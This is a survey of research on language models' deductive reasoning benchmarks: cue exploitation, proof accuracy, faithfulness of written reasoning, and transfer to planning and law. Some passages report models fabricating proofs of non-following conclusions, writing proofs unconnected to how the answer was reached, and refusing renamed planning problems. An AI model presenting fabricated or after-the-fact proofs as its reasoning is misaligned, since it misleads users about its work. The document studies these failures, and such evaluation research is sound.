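Wrong turns in reasoning have largely disappeared on short chains of if-then rules. Arkoudas and Batzoglou noted in 2025 that GPT-4o scored above 98 percent on PrOntoQA. That score measures only answers, but wrong turns had reduced InstructGPT's answers to chance accuracy on the harder versions, so a model that still took them regularly would be very unlikely to score 98. Many models also did well on a ProofGrid family that resembles rule-and-fact problems. Its tasks form a pyramid, and each can start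 only when two tasks below it are finished. A naive proof goes through every combination of ways to complete the bottom row, so it grows exponentially with the pyramid's height. A good proof establishes one level at a time and reuses the results. According to its English outline, o4-mini's proof for a pyramid of height 5 took the second approach.

Models fail again when there is more to search. ProofGrid's 2025 version includes 300 harder problems on graph colouring, fitting pigeons into holes and similar constraints. The model writes these proofs in a language with one kind of step, which can draw any valid conclusion from up to five earlier statements. It doesn't have to name inference rules or spell out routine details. Grok 4 proved 51 percent of the problems, GPT-5 40 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36 percent and o3 23 percent. These scores include automatic syntax repairs, which added only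 2 to 8 points, so notation was a small part of the difficulty. The models also had to find intermediate results that were both true and worth proving, and they often failed to do so.

Models' scores also depend on the proof system. Arkoudas and Batzoglou posed 200 problems, shorter on average than the easy ones above, in a Hilbert system, where a proof may use only the given premises, modus ponens and instances of three axiom patterns. A model has to guess which instance of an axiom will be useful many lines later. Even with minor slips forgiven, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 71 percent, GPT-5.2 39 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 14 percent, although all three had scored 98 or 99 percent on the easy problems in natural deduction. Gemini solved six of 50 longer problems.

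Some models still fail on plain deduction as well. In the long proofs described in the previous section, gpt-oss-120b overlooked premises, which looked more like an incomplete search than an invalid inference.

#### High step accuracy, low proof accuracy

A proof needs all its steps, so a model can be good at steps and poor at proofs. One ProofGrid task from 2025 gives a chain of equations with the justifications removed, and the model has to supply the right one for every step:

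| Model | Steps justified correctly | Whole proofs justified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 90% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 29% |
| o4-mini | 81% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 9% |

The same caution applies to PrOntoQA's step figures. If 94 percent of a model's steps are valid and errors are independent, about a quarter of its five-step proofs will contain at least one invalid step.

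LogicGraph (2026) provides further evidence that models can reach right conclusions through wrong steps of the kinds described earlier. Wu and colleagues illustrate one of these errors, the invented premise, with a model that reads that John visits the hospital and then reasons from the premise that he has cancer.

### Does a valid proof show how the model reached its answer?

Three properties of a written step are easy to confuse. A step is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. It is useful if it lies on a path to the query. It is causally responsible if the model would have answered differently, or been less likely to give the same answer, without it. "Ana is calm" is valid but not useful. "Ana is careful" is both, but a model could have been just as likely to answer "true" without it, perhaps because Ana and reliability come up often enough in the theory. An invalid step can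 also be causally responsible, as when a model answers that Ben is reliable because it wrongly derived that he is careful.

The graders described earlier judge whether a step is valid and useful, which depends only on the text. To find out whether a step caused the answer, a researcher has to know how the model produced it or change something and see what happens.

#### The order of writing

Language models write from left to right, so a written step can influence an answer only if it comes before it. In ProofWriter's all-at-once format, the answer comes before the proof, so the written proof can't have led the model to its answer, even when the proof is perfect. This makes the gap at depth 5 less puzzling, because the model was doing two tasks: giving an answer, then writing a proof consistent with it. Tafjord and colleagues accept that such proofs are written after the fact and may not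 reflect the steps the model would actually take.

In PrOntoQA, the reasoning comes before the label, so the steps could have shaped the answer. Wrong turns and wrong labels occurred together, as one would expect if the steps did shape the answer. But Saparov and He did not alter any steps to test this, and a problem that is hard for other reasons could produce both. In LogiNumSynth, the answer also comes last, but the process score depends on the summary, which may imperfectly report work the model has already done.

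A system can also force the answer to depend on the steps. The iterative ProofWriter model takes only the theory and its own earlier conclusions as input, and a program searches those conclusions for the query. If the model never derives "Ana is careful", it can't use that fact later. *LogicTrack* (2026) applies a similar idea to general-purpose models. The model proposes one step at a time and must include the context and any background knowledge it uses, such as "a father is a parent". A solver checks that the conclusion follows before the system adds it to the established results, so the next step builds only on verified conclusions.

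Even so, this shows only how the steps depend on each other. A model might reach a single correct conclusion by matching words, and the chain would look the same. The iterative model got 98.8 percent of the depth-5 answers right, but only 86.4 percent of its assembled proofs matched a recorded one, so some true conclusions came with support that was wrong or at least included something unnecessary.

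#### Does a model accept its own steps?

A step that a model generates but then rejects is unlikely to express anything the model can reliably infer. Tafjord and colleagues tested for such steps in closed-world problems, as described earlier, and found similar results in open-world ones. For the all-at-once model trained to depth 3, 35.1 percent of the depth-5 proofs were correct, but only 16.4 percent were both correct and confirmed by the model at every step. Training to depth 5 raised these figures to 91.4 and 90.8 percent, almost closing the gap.

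Arkoudas and Batzoglou ran a similar test on nine much stronger models. They took every step from each model's proofs of 300 hard problems, asked the model separately whether the conclusion followed, and counted a proof as inconsistent if the model rejected at least one of its steps. They report the results as an "epistemic stability index":

ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5x) / log 6

Here x is the share of inconsistent proofs. An index of 1 means that the model stood by all its proofs, and an index of 0 means that it rejected part of every one. The logarithm makes small amounts of inconsistency lower the index sharply, so 1 minus the index is not the share of inconsistent proofs. To recover that share, one has to solve the formula for x:

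x = (6^(1 − ESI) − 1) / 5

| Model | Index | Proofs with a step the model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.62 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 20% |
| o3 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.38 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 54% |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou treat the index itself as a probability and report nearly 40 percent for GPT-5.2, about twice what their formula gives. The corrected figures are still high for models that do so well on the easier problems.

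They also calculated the index for incorrect proofs alone, getting 0.38 for GPT-5.2 and 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or 41 and 73 percent after the same conversion. Gemini could therefore recognise a faulty step in most of its failed proofs when given that step on its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou see this as a failure to apply an existing skill during a longer task. This result also means a second pass by the same model could catch many of the errors.

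A model's acceptance of every step in its proof is weaker evidence than its rejection of a step. Acceptance shows that the proof agrees with the model's judgments about single inferences, but the model may not have made those inferences while producing the answer.

Models can also write proofs of conclusions that don't follow. In one puzzle, people sit around a table, and if at least one pair of neighbours is alike (both tall, or both not tall), then everyone is tall. With an odd number of seats, two neighbours must be alike, so everyone is tall. With an even number, tall people and others can alternate, so the conclusion doesn't follow. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked reasoning models to prove the even version, stated in formal logic, most of them fabricated a proof. o3 also sometimes described a sound strategy in English but gave a formal "proof" that merely cited dozens of premises and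 asserted the conclusion in one line.

#### Changing the steps

The most direct way to test whether a model's written reasoning causes its answer is to edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) did this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. The edits often changed the answer on some tasks but left it mostly the same on others. Faithfulness in this sense therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and a result from one benchmark may not hold for another.

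Gold derivation graphs would suit experiments that alter a step in a model's written reasoning. A tester could replace "Ana is careful" with "Ana is not careful" in a half-finished response, and the graph would show which later conclusions should change. If the model still answered "true" without correcting the altered step, its answer probably did not depend on that step.

Training experiments raise a different doubt, about whether models need correct reasoning traces to learn to answer correctly. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on maze problems whose solutions came with traces of A*, a standard search algorithm. Because the algorithm is known, a program could check every step of a trace, much as with a gold derivation. Models trained on correct traces found more solutions than models trained on solutions alone, but they sometimes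 reached a correct solution after an invalid trace. When the researchers instead paired each training problem with an unrelated trace, performance stayed about the same, and it improved on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

In that setting, the traces can't have helped by describing how to solve the problem at hand. They may have helped by allowing the model more computation before it had to answer, or in some other way that doesn't depend on their meaning. These were small models trained from scratch on one kind of puzzle, and a large model that reasons in English may make much more use of what its steps mean. Even so, given this experiment, we can't conclude that a model follows written derivations just because it answers better after training on them.

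## Can a model score well without reasoning?

A model can answer correctly without deducing anything if some other feature of the problem reveals the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, on a class of simple problems called SimpleLogic. BERT solved almost all the test problems generated by the same program as its training problems. On the deepest SimpleLogic problems generated by a different program, it did little better than chance.

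### Two ways of sampling the same problems

Each SimpleLogic problem describes one person, Alice, using 5 to 30 adjectives. The rules have one to three conditions and no negation. Problems have a depth of at most 6 and use the closed-world reading. All sentences follow a fixed template, so unfamiliar wording can't cause errors.

Rule-priority sampling writes facts and rules at random, then runs forward chaining to find out whether the query follows, much as RuleTaker does. Label-priority sampling chooses the answers first, deciding at random which adjectives are true of Alice, for example that she is tall and careful but not old. It then writes random rules consistent with these choices, so it may write "tall people are careful" but not "tall people are old", which would make a false statement provable. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but some problems are common in one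 sample and rare in the other.

Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT has the capacity to solve the task by setting its parameters by hand so that it carries out forward chaining. The first layer parses the text, each later layer performs one round of inference, and the last layer also checks whether the query has been derived, so a BERT with n layers can solve any SimpleLogic problem that takes up to n − 2 rounds. Their hand-built model solved every problem up to depth 10, so if a trained BERT fails at depth 6, it fails because of what it learned.

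They then trained BERT in the usual way, on labelled examples. These are the accuracies in percent at four of the seven depths:

| Training sample | Test sample | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
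| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Modified label-priority | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

In the fourth row, a model that solved 99 percent of six-level problems from its own sample solved only 53 percent of two-level problems from the other. Training on both samples didn't fix the problem. When Zhang and colleagues changed the label-priority program slightly so that queries had more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2 percent.

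"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" concludes that BERT had not learned to reason. BERT's scores show that it had not learned forward chaining exactly, since that procedure works on any sample, but they don't show that it had learned only cues, meaning features that predict a label without establishing it. The model trained on rule-priority problems still got 90 percent of the label-priority problems right at depth 4. A rough version of forward chaining, supplemented by cues on harder problems, would also fit the results.

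### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

One cue is the number of rules. In a theory without negation, an extra rule can make more statements provable but cannot make a provable one unprovable, so a randomly chosen query is more likely to be true when the theory has more rules. In the rule-priority sample, the answer was "true" for 49.9 percent of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7 percent of those with 80. Average rule length is another cue, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

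To test whether BERT used the number of rules to predict answers, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until "true" and "false" were equally common at each rule count up to 80. The original model's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5 to 88.3 percent on this balanced sample, so it had relied partly on the number of rules. A model trained on balanced problems scored 68.1 percent on label-priority problems at depth 6, up from 57.3. It still scored 26 points higher on its own sample, so the number of rules can explain only part of the failure.

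Balancing several cues at once quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a share p of the problems with a certain feature have the more common label. A balanced set of N such problems needs N/2 with the rarer label, and these make up only 1 − p of what the program draws. The program therefore has to draw k times as many problems as it keeps, where

k = 1 / (2(1 − p)).

Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts, the share that are true (p) is about 91 percent, and k is about 5.5. Also restricting average rule length to a narrow range raises p to 97.5 percent and k to 20. If the number of rules is fixed at 58 as well, p is 99.1 percent and k is about 56. Nobody can list every possible cue either, so balancing a dataset protects only against the cues its designers thought of.

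Editing problems is more efficient than discarding them. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) give each problem a near-identical twin with the opposite answer. To make a provable query unprovable, their program removes facts or rules until no proof remains, then adds similar ones that don't help prove the query to compensate. To make an unprovable query provable, it adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another with the same conclusion. Adding the twins reduced the label's correlation with the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02, and its correlation with the number of times the query's adjective appears from 0.43 to 0.08. They note that more complex cues may remain.

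### Do newer models have the same weakness?

Small models trained for one task can still score well without reasoning. Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers with a modern design on rule-priority problems, using the twins and two other improvements. At depth 6, an eight-layer model that had to answer directly scored 95 percent on new rule-priority problems and 62 percent on label-priority ones, a gap nearly as large as BERT's.

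Training models to write out their steps as well as to answer directly raised their accuracy when answering directly on label-priority problems by about 19 points on average. The twins added 7 points in models with this training but had no clear effect in the others, perhaps because a model that depends on cues has little left to learn from once those cues are gone. Much deeper models, with up to 128 layers, did about as well answering directly as with written steps, but only at reasoning depths they had seen in training.

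*Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) found a related failure in T5 and GPT models fine-tuned on syllogisms, arguments such as "all cats are mammals and all mammals are animals, so all cats are animals". Models trained on chains of all lengths handled short ones almost perfectly, but models that had not seen short chains in training did poorly on them, especially on the shortest. Short chains should be easier than long ones for a model that chains statements one at a time.

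BERT could learn the peculiarities of one sampler from hundreds of thousands of labelled problems. A general-purpose model given a single problem in a prompt can't pick up the pattern that 80 rules usually mean "true", unless it was trained on similar data. It can also write out its steps. According to Vompa and Tammet, recent open models are strong at deduction when they do so but weaker when they have to answer directly.

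The certified problems described earlier are better evidence about such models, because they include all three labels. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on every query whose answer was "entailment" or "contradiction", and all the models tested got 97 to 99 percent of the undetermined queries right. A bias toward one label can't produce both results. (It could explain gpt-oss-120b's high score on undetermined queries, since that model also answers "neutral" when it fails to find a proof.)

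A near-perfect score may not show that a model can reason if the test's answers are unbalanced. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen open-weight models chains of up to 128 if-then rules, and most models answered almost all of them correctly. But the right answer was always "true", both in this test and in a second one with added distractors. In a third test, one premise contradicted an intermediate conclusion, and only "indeterminate" earned credit. Models tuned to follow instructions scored about zero, while models trained to reason at length did better but were still unreliable.

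Islam and colleagues identify contradictions as the models' weakest point, but a program that always answered "true" would get almost the same scores as the instruction-tuned models. The prompt also didn't say how to treat contradictory premises, which entail every conclusion in classical logic and so could justify answering "true". Adding chains with a missing rule, where the right answer is "indeterminate", would show whether the models follow the chain at all.

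### Cues in published datasets

The wording of the query can also reveal the answer. Juran and colleagues found that in ProofWriter's test questions, the query is negated in 96 percent of contradictions but 7 percent of entailments. A model that answers "contradiction" when the query is negated and "entailment" otherwise therefore scores 94.5 percent on questions with one of these two labels.

This is probably because generators make false queries by negating provable conclusions, most of which are positive, so false queries tend to contain "not". In RuleTaker's closed-world version, added queries about unprovable statements largely hide this pattern, because they contain "not" when they are true and usually don't when they are false. Under the open-world reading, these added queries are all "unknown", so among the remaining queries "not" is again a clue that the answer is false.

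This cue can change which training data looks better. Juran and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-0.6B on a mixture of their certified problems and another on problems generated in the style of FLD×2. The FLD×2-style model scored 94 percent on ProofWriter, and the certified model scored 86 percent. On the 22 questions where the cue gives the wrong answer, the certified model led by 17 points. That is a very small sample, and the lead disappeared with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Still, once a cue is known, scoring such questions separately takes little work.

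In the Boxes data, the last sentence that names an object always states where it is, so a model can answer correctly while ignoring everything that happened to the object earlier. In a harder version, operations move a box's contents without naming them. Relying on the last mention then gives the right answer in 82 percent of cases after one operation and 54 percent after five or more.

Juran and colleagues also found cues in their own training data, some of which had distorted their first results:

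- In one training set, the undetermined problems came from a different generator than the others. The model apparently learned to tell the generators apart by style, and scored 32 percent on FLD×2. With undetermined problems from the same generator as the rest, it scored 60 percent.
- A simple word-based classifier that saw only the query got 48 percent of the labels right, where guessing gives 33. The inference rules couldn't refute a general statement, so no such query ever had the label "contradiction". Adding two rules reduced the score to 39 percent.
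- Training on problems with more mandatory steps seemed to raise accuracy by 11 points on QMLTP, a set of modal logic problems. The deeper proofs more often ended in a negated contradiction, and negation also predicts the label in QMLTP. After the researchers balanced negation in the training data, no test showed a reliable difference.

### What happens when a necessary premise is missing?

Deleting one necessary sentence, such as F1 in the running example, is a strong test of whether a model relies on surface cues, because the right answer changes while nearly all the text stays the same. A model that relies on these cues will tend to give the same answer to both versions.

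Small trained models often score well without reasoning, as the earlier results for RoBERTa and Qwen3-0.6B showed. Paraphrasing the problems made no difference for Qwen3-0.6B. Its training data included undetermined problems made by deleting a premise from a proof, but training on them did not teach the model to check for such cases.

Much stronger models show signs of the same tendency. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed a single necessary example from linguistic puzzles, in which a solver works out how a language functions from sample data. Three frontier models almost never declined to answer, even though they were instructed to when the information was insufficient, and their scores fell only slightly. These puzzles require more guesswork than deduction does, so the result may not apply to rule-and-fact problems. The high scores on undetermined certified problems suggest that some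 current models detect a missing premise when the task is purely deductive.

The tester also has to be sure that the deleted sentence was necessary. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) picks a random sentence containing a number, deletes it from the problem, and asks a language model whether the problem is still solvable. If that model misses an alternative solution, the test will penalise a correct answer. When the problem is a formal theory, a solver can determine whether the answer still follows without the deleted sentence.

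A paired test can also contain a cue that lets a model answer without reasoning. If F1 is removed from the running example, "tall" appears only as a condition of R1, and no fact or rule supplies it. A model could answer "neutral" whenever it finds an unsupported condition, without chaining any rules. Distractors with unsupported conditions make this strategy useless, as long as they appear in both versions of the problem.

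### How much does real-world knowledge help?

PrOntoQA uses true, scrambled and invented hierarchies to separate deduction from prior knowledge. Saparov and He found that InstructGPT did much better with the true hierarchies than with the invented ones. With the true hierarchies, its accuracy did not drop between three and five steps, apparently because it could skip steps using what it already knew. It did only slightly worse with the scrambled hierarchies than with the invented ones, so knowledge that contradicted the text did little additional harm.

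Knowledge of the world may explain only part of the advantage of the true hierarchies. Saparov and He wrote only three true hierarchies by hand, whereas the program generated a new hierarchy for each problem in the other conditions. In the true condition, some worked examples in the prompt therefore probably used the same categories and rules as the question.

Prior knowledge can help today's models too. When *Load-Bearing Context* removed a puzzle's entire context, the three frontier models still got some answers right, either from memory or by luck.

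Invented words largely remove the help a model gets from prior knowledge. According to *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025), the designers of the JustLogic benchmark also wanted to make such knowledge less useful, and the study itself replaces words with basic symbols. Symbols can still give clues, however. Islam and colleagues used random strings because the letters A, B and C in their early prototypes revealed the order of the chain.

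None of this removes structural cues such as the number of rules. A score on invented words also does not measure how well a model reasons when it has strong beliefs about the subject, as it usually does outside a benchmark.

### Does generating new problems prevent contamination?

A published test set can end up in a model's training text, and the model may then memorize the answers. Testers can avoid this by using a generator to produce new problems for each evaluation. But a model trained on the generator's earlier output will still have learned its sentence templates, typical proof shapes and label cues.

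This familiarity can be worth a lot. Juran and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on 3,000 examples from either FLD×2 or ProverQA and tested each version on both. The table shows how often the model chose correctly between "entailment" and "contradiction":

| Training data | FLD×2 test | ProverQA test |
|---|---|---|
| FLD×2 | 82% | 64% |
| ProverQA | 62% | 80% |

Each version scores about 18 points higher on new problems from its own source than on problems from another source, so the 82 and the 80 alone would overstate how well the two versions do more generally. The advantage does not necessarily come from cues. A model trained on FLD×2 could also learn useful conventions, such as that "something" usually means "everything" in that dataset.

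Fine-tuning can also help very small models. Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, fine-tuned six models with at most 355 million parameters on 1,800 worked examples from an extended version of PrOntoQA. Even without examples in the prompt, the models then did much better on four of its six deduction rules, but not on proof by cases or proof by contradiction. Because the test problems came from the same generator as the training examples, the gains could reflect better deduction or a better command of the format.

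Some benchmark designers check that training and test problems don't overlap. *SLR* (2025), which generates problems where a model must discover a hidden rule, verifies that no training rule recurs in the test set. Comparing words isn't enough, because "there exists a red car" and "all cars are red" share vocabulary but differ in meaning. This check keeps specific rules from leaking, but the same program still generates both sets.

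A test on a second generator, with different templates and a different sampling method, is more informative. If accuracy holds up, the model's skill is at least not specific to one generator. But one extra generator may not be enough, since BERT mastered two samples of SimpleLogic and failed on a third.

### Does grading the steps solve the problem?

A model can guess a label from a cue without knowing which premises prove it. Juran and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen3-0.6B to write proofs, and gave credit only if the answer was right and the cited premises were enough to prove it. After training on certified problems, the model succeeded on 63 percent of new certified problems but on only 10 percent of ProofWriter's. Models of the same size that only chose between two labels scored at least 78 percent on ProofWriter. The 10 and 78 percent figures aren't directly comparable, because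 the training and scoring differed, but a gap this large is what we would expect if labels are much easier to guess than proofs.

As with LogicGraph's checks, a model could pass by citing every premise. On the certified problems, randomly chosen sets of as many premises as the model cited would have passed 29 percent of the time. When the researchers also required that every cited premise be necessary, the model's score fell from 63 to 52 percent. They did not check the intermediate steps, so even proofs that met this requirement could contain invalid inferences.

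## Do results on synthetic rules carry over to other reasoning?

A model's score on synthetic rule-and-fact problems might predict how well it reasons on other tasks, and training on such problems might improve its reasoning on those tasks. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, spelling test scores may predict who writes good essays even if practising spelling doesn't improve anyone's essays.

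Researchers have tested the training claim more carefully than the prediction claim, sometimes with controls that rule out other explanations. The evidence about prediction is mostly indirect. It comes from changing the wording or source of the rules and checking whether scores drop.

### Changing the words

The first datasets included tests of whether results carry over to rules written in people's own words. RoBERTa scored high on RuleTaker's template-generated problems but did poorly on paraphrased ones. Adding paraphrases to its training closed nearly all of the gap. ProofWriter was also tested on hand-written theories, but most queries about them needed no inference.

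Planning is a harsher test. In Blocksworld, the text describes an arrangement of blocks, a goal, and rules about which moves are possible. For example, a hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. The solver writes a sequence of moves instead of a proof, but it still has to check conditions and work out consequences from stated rules. Mystery Blocksworld renames the moves and properties, so "pick up" might become "attack", but the plans have the same steps apart from the new names.

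*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 600 small problems in both versions. The best model before OpenAI's o1, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 percent of the ordinary problems and 0.8 percent of the renamed ones. None of these earlier models reached 5 percent on the renamed problems, even with a worked example, though Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer them. The early reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the renamed ones. Because o1-preview might have seen the published renaming in training, the researchers also tested it with random strings as names, and it solved 37.3 percent.

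Newer models' scores drop much less. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and replaced every name with a random string. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones. The two test sets differ greatly in difficulty, so only the drops within each row can be compared.

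| Model | Test set | Familiar names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 600 small problems | 63% | 1% |
| o1-preview | 600 small problems | 98% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 hard tasks | 6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 hard tasks | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 360 hard tasks | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 hard tasks | 68% | 64% |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, so it might have drawn on remembered strategies. But recognition doesn't explain its success, because by the published counts it lost seven tasks in the domains it recognised and seven in those it didn't.

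The original Mystery Blocksworld problems are now easy for strong models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash used no planning software and averaged 97 percent on four sets of planning problems that include them.

Wording still matters for some models. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the words for properties and relations in Blocksworld without changing any optimal plan. The language model they tested wrote valid plans for 67.5 percent of problems with no words renamed and 40.0 percent with all of them renamed. With renaming, it wrote more malformed moves and more moves whose conditions did not hold, but it never refused to answer.

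Rule-and-fact benchmarks with invented words resemble the renamed problems. In 2024, Llama 3.1 405B could plan with ordinary blocks much better than its Mystery Blocksworld scores suggested, but its scores on ordinary blocks overstated its grasp of the rules. For models of that generation, a score in one vocabulary was a poor predictor of performance in the other. It is a better predictor for the strongest recent models, whose scores drop only a few points when the problems are renamed.

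### Tax law and baggage fees

Real rules differ from synthetic ones in more than vocabulary. *RuleArena* (2024) takes its rules from American Airlines' fee policy, the US tax authority and the National Basketball Association's labour agreement. A solver has to calculate what a family owes or decide whether a player trade is legal.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) reuses the airline cases and adds tax, housing and immigration law, for a total of 6,232 tasks. ("Deontic" refers to reasoning about obligations, permissions and prohibitions.) The tax problems come with about 6,100 tokens (words or parts of words) of statute and about 80 tokens of facts. The paper reports scores on subsets of especially hard problems, so the results understate how well models do on a typical case.

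| Hard subset | Problems | Best score | Commonest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35 | 44% (o3) | wrong facts about the case |
| Airline fees | 80 | 91% (o3) | arithmetic and thresholds |
| State housing law | 78 | 47 (GPT-5.1) | wrong rule |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 72 (GPT-5.1) | wrong rule |

The first two scores are accuracies. The others are macro-F1, which averages performance over the two possible answers and would be about 50 for random guessing on a balanced set. The subsets are small, so the tax score could plausibly be from 29 to 60 percent. All the models are from 2025.

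In two of the three ways of posing the problems, the model translates the statute and the case into Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and rules, and a Prolog system does the deduction. Dou and colleagues classified the errors from these runs, on problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed at every attempt. Over 93 percent of the errors on housing law came from applying the wrong rule, and about half of those on tax came from encoding the facts wrongly, for example a person's filing status. RuleTaker tests for mistakes in deduction, which a Prolog system can't make, so a model with a perfect RuleTaker score could still have failed in these ways.

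How a problem is presented affects accuracy as much as the rules do. On the airline problems, o3 was right 38 percent of the time when it answered directly, 19 percent when it wrote a program without examples, and 91 percent when the prompt included example programs. It's hard to say which of these figures a score on a synthetic benchmark should predict.

Finding a rule in a long text is only part of the difficulty. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) let models look up parts of the statutes on demand. This raised the best results on the hard subsets, but weaker models often did worse on the numerical tasks while using far more tokens.

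### Do the rankings agree?

A rule-and-fact benchmark could still be a useful predictor if it ranked models in the same order as a test of reasoning on real material, even if the absolute scores differed. To show this, a study would need to give many models both tests. It would also have to show that the synthetic score adds information beyond the models' general ability, since more capable models tend to do better at nearly everything.

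Two studies of other kinds of problems offer partial evidence. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that the accuracy of 12 models on syllogisms closely matched their order on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot replies. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. *PetriBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about systems that change state, also ranks models much as broad ability indices do, though its ranking matches an index of long-context reasoning less closely. Neither study separates logic from general ability or covers rule-and-fact problems, so they don't settle whether rule-and-fact scores predict anything more specific than general ability.

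As reported in earlier sections, o3 did far better than GPT-5.1 on LogicGraph, but GPT-5.1 was well ahead on ProofGrid's easier problems, and both scored 44 percent on the hard tax problems. If two models can swap places between logic benchmarks, neither benchmark alone is a safe guide to performance on tax law. However, the reversal might be due to GPT-5.1's reasoning setting on LogicGraph, which was not reported.

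Small models' absolute scores on different benchmarks can differ widely. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B scored 75 percent on ProofWriter and 8 percent on *RuleArena*. Part of this difference comes from guessing, which earns points on ProofWriter because it has only a few possible labels, but earns almost none when the answer is a sum of money.

### Does training on synthetic rules help elsewhere?

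Three of the generators described earlier come with training results on outside benchmarks. The table shows average scores before and after training.

| Training data | Model | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD×2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 31 varied benchmarks | 47.9 | 52.0 |
| LogiNumSynth | Llama 3.2 1B | 4 logic benchmarks | 34.8 | 35.3 |
| LogiNumSynth | Llama 3.2 1B | 6 maths benchmarks | 37.3 | 38.4 |
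| LogiNumSynth | Qwen3-1.7B | 4 logic benchmarks | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| LogiNumSynth | Qwen3-1.7B | 6 maths benchmarks | 72.5 | 73.2 |
| ScaleLogic | Qwen3-4B | 8 maths and science benchmarks | 49.4 | 60.1 |
| ScaleLogic | Qwen3-8B | 8 maths and science benchmarks | 50.9 | 60.5 |

All the averages rose, but that alone doesn't show that the model learned to reason. Any further training can raise scores by teaching a model to follow instructions more closely, put its answer in the expected place or write more before answering.

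Morishita and colleagues addressed this for FLD×2 by training on the weakened versions of the corpus described earlier. These versions raised the average less than the full corpus did, so the design of the problems mattered, but each still produced well over half of the full corpus's gain.

Liu and colleagues' main results compare each model only with itself before training. Scores rose on all 14 outside benchmarks for both models, which would be unlikely if the training had no effect. But most of the gains were small. The largest were 10.2 points on FOLIO for Qwen and 10.5 on LogiQA, a reading and logic test, for Llama. On *RuleArena*, the benchmark closest to everyday rules, Qwen went from 8.2 to 10.3 percent and Llama from 2.0 to 2.6. Without a comparison to training on other problems of the same length and format, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the logic.

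#### Controls for reinforcement learning

ScaleLogic has much stronger controls. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning. The model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for each right answer. They repeated the training on the same problems with other rewards, and trained another copy to imitate correct proofs. The next table shows all versions after similar amounts of training on depth-8 problems in the richest logic.

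| Training on the same problems | New ScaleLogic problems | Eight outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 49.4 |
| Reward for right answers | 90% | 55.7 |
| Reward for correct format only | 37% | 49.4 |
| Random reward | 32% | 48.1 |
| Imitating gold proofs | 97% | 24.1 |

Format and mere exposure to the problems can't explain the gain, because the model received a reward only for correct answers. It also improved on other logic tests, including a rise from 65 to 75 percent on ZebraLogic's grid puzzles.

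The last row shows the risk of judging training by the test it was built for. The model that imitated gold proofs did best on ScaleLogic but lost half its score everywhere else, falling to 4 percent on ZebraLogic. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overspecialisation and forgetting. Imitation doesn't always cause such losses. Liu and colleagues also trained their models on examples, but they updated only a small set of added parameters and sometimes used an optimiser designed to limit forgetting, and their models kept their other skills.

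It is less clear what the model learned from the rewards. Its responses grew from about 1,700 to 5,600 tokens during training, whereas training with the two uninformative rewards made responses shorter. Wang and colleagues had switched off Qwen's built-in thinking mode, so the training may partly have taught the model to reason at length again. Longer reasoning would help with competition mathematics whether or not the practice problems involved rules and facts.

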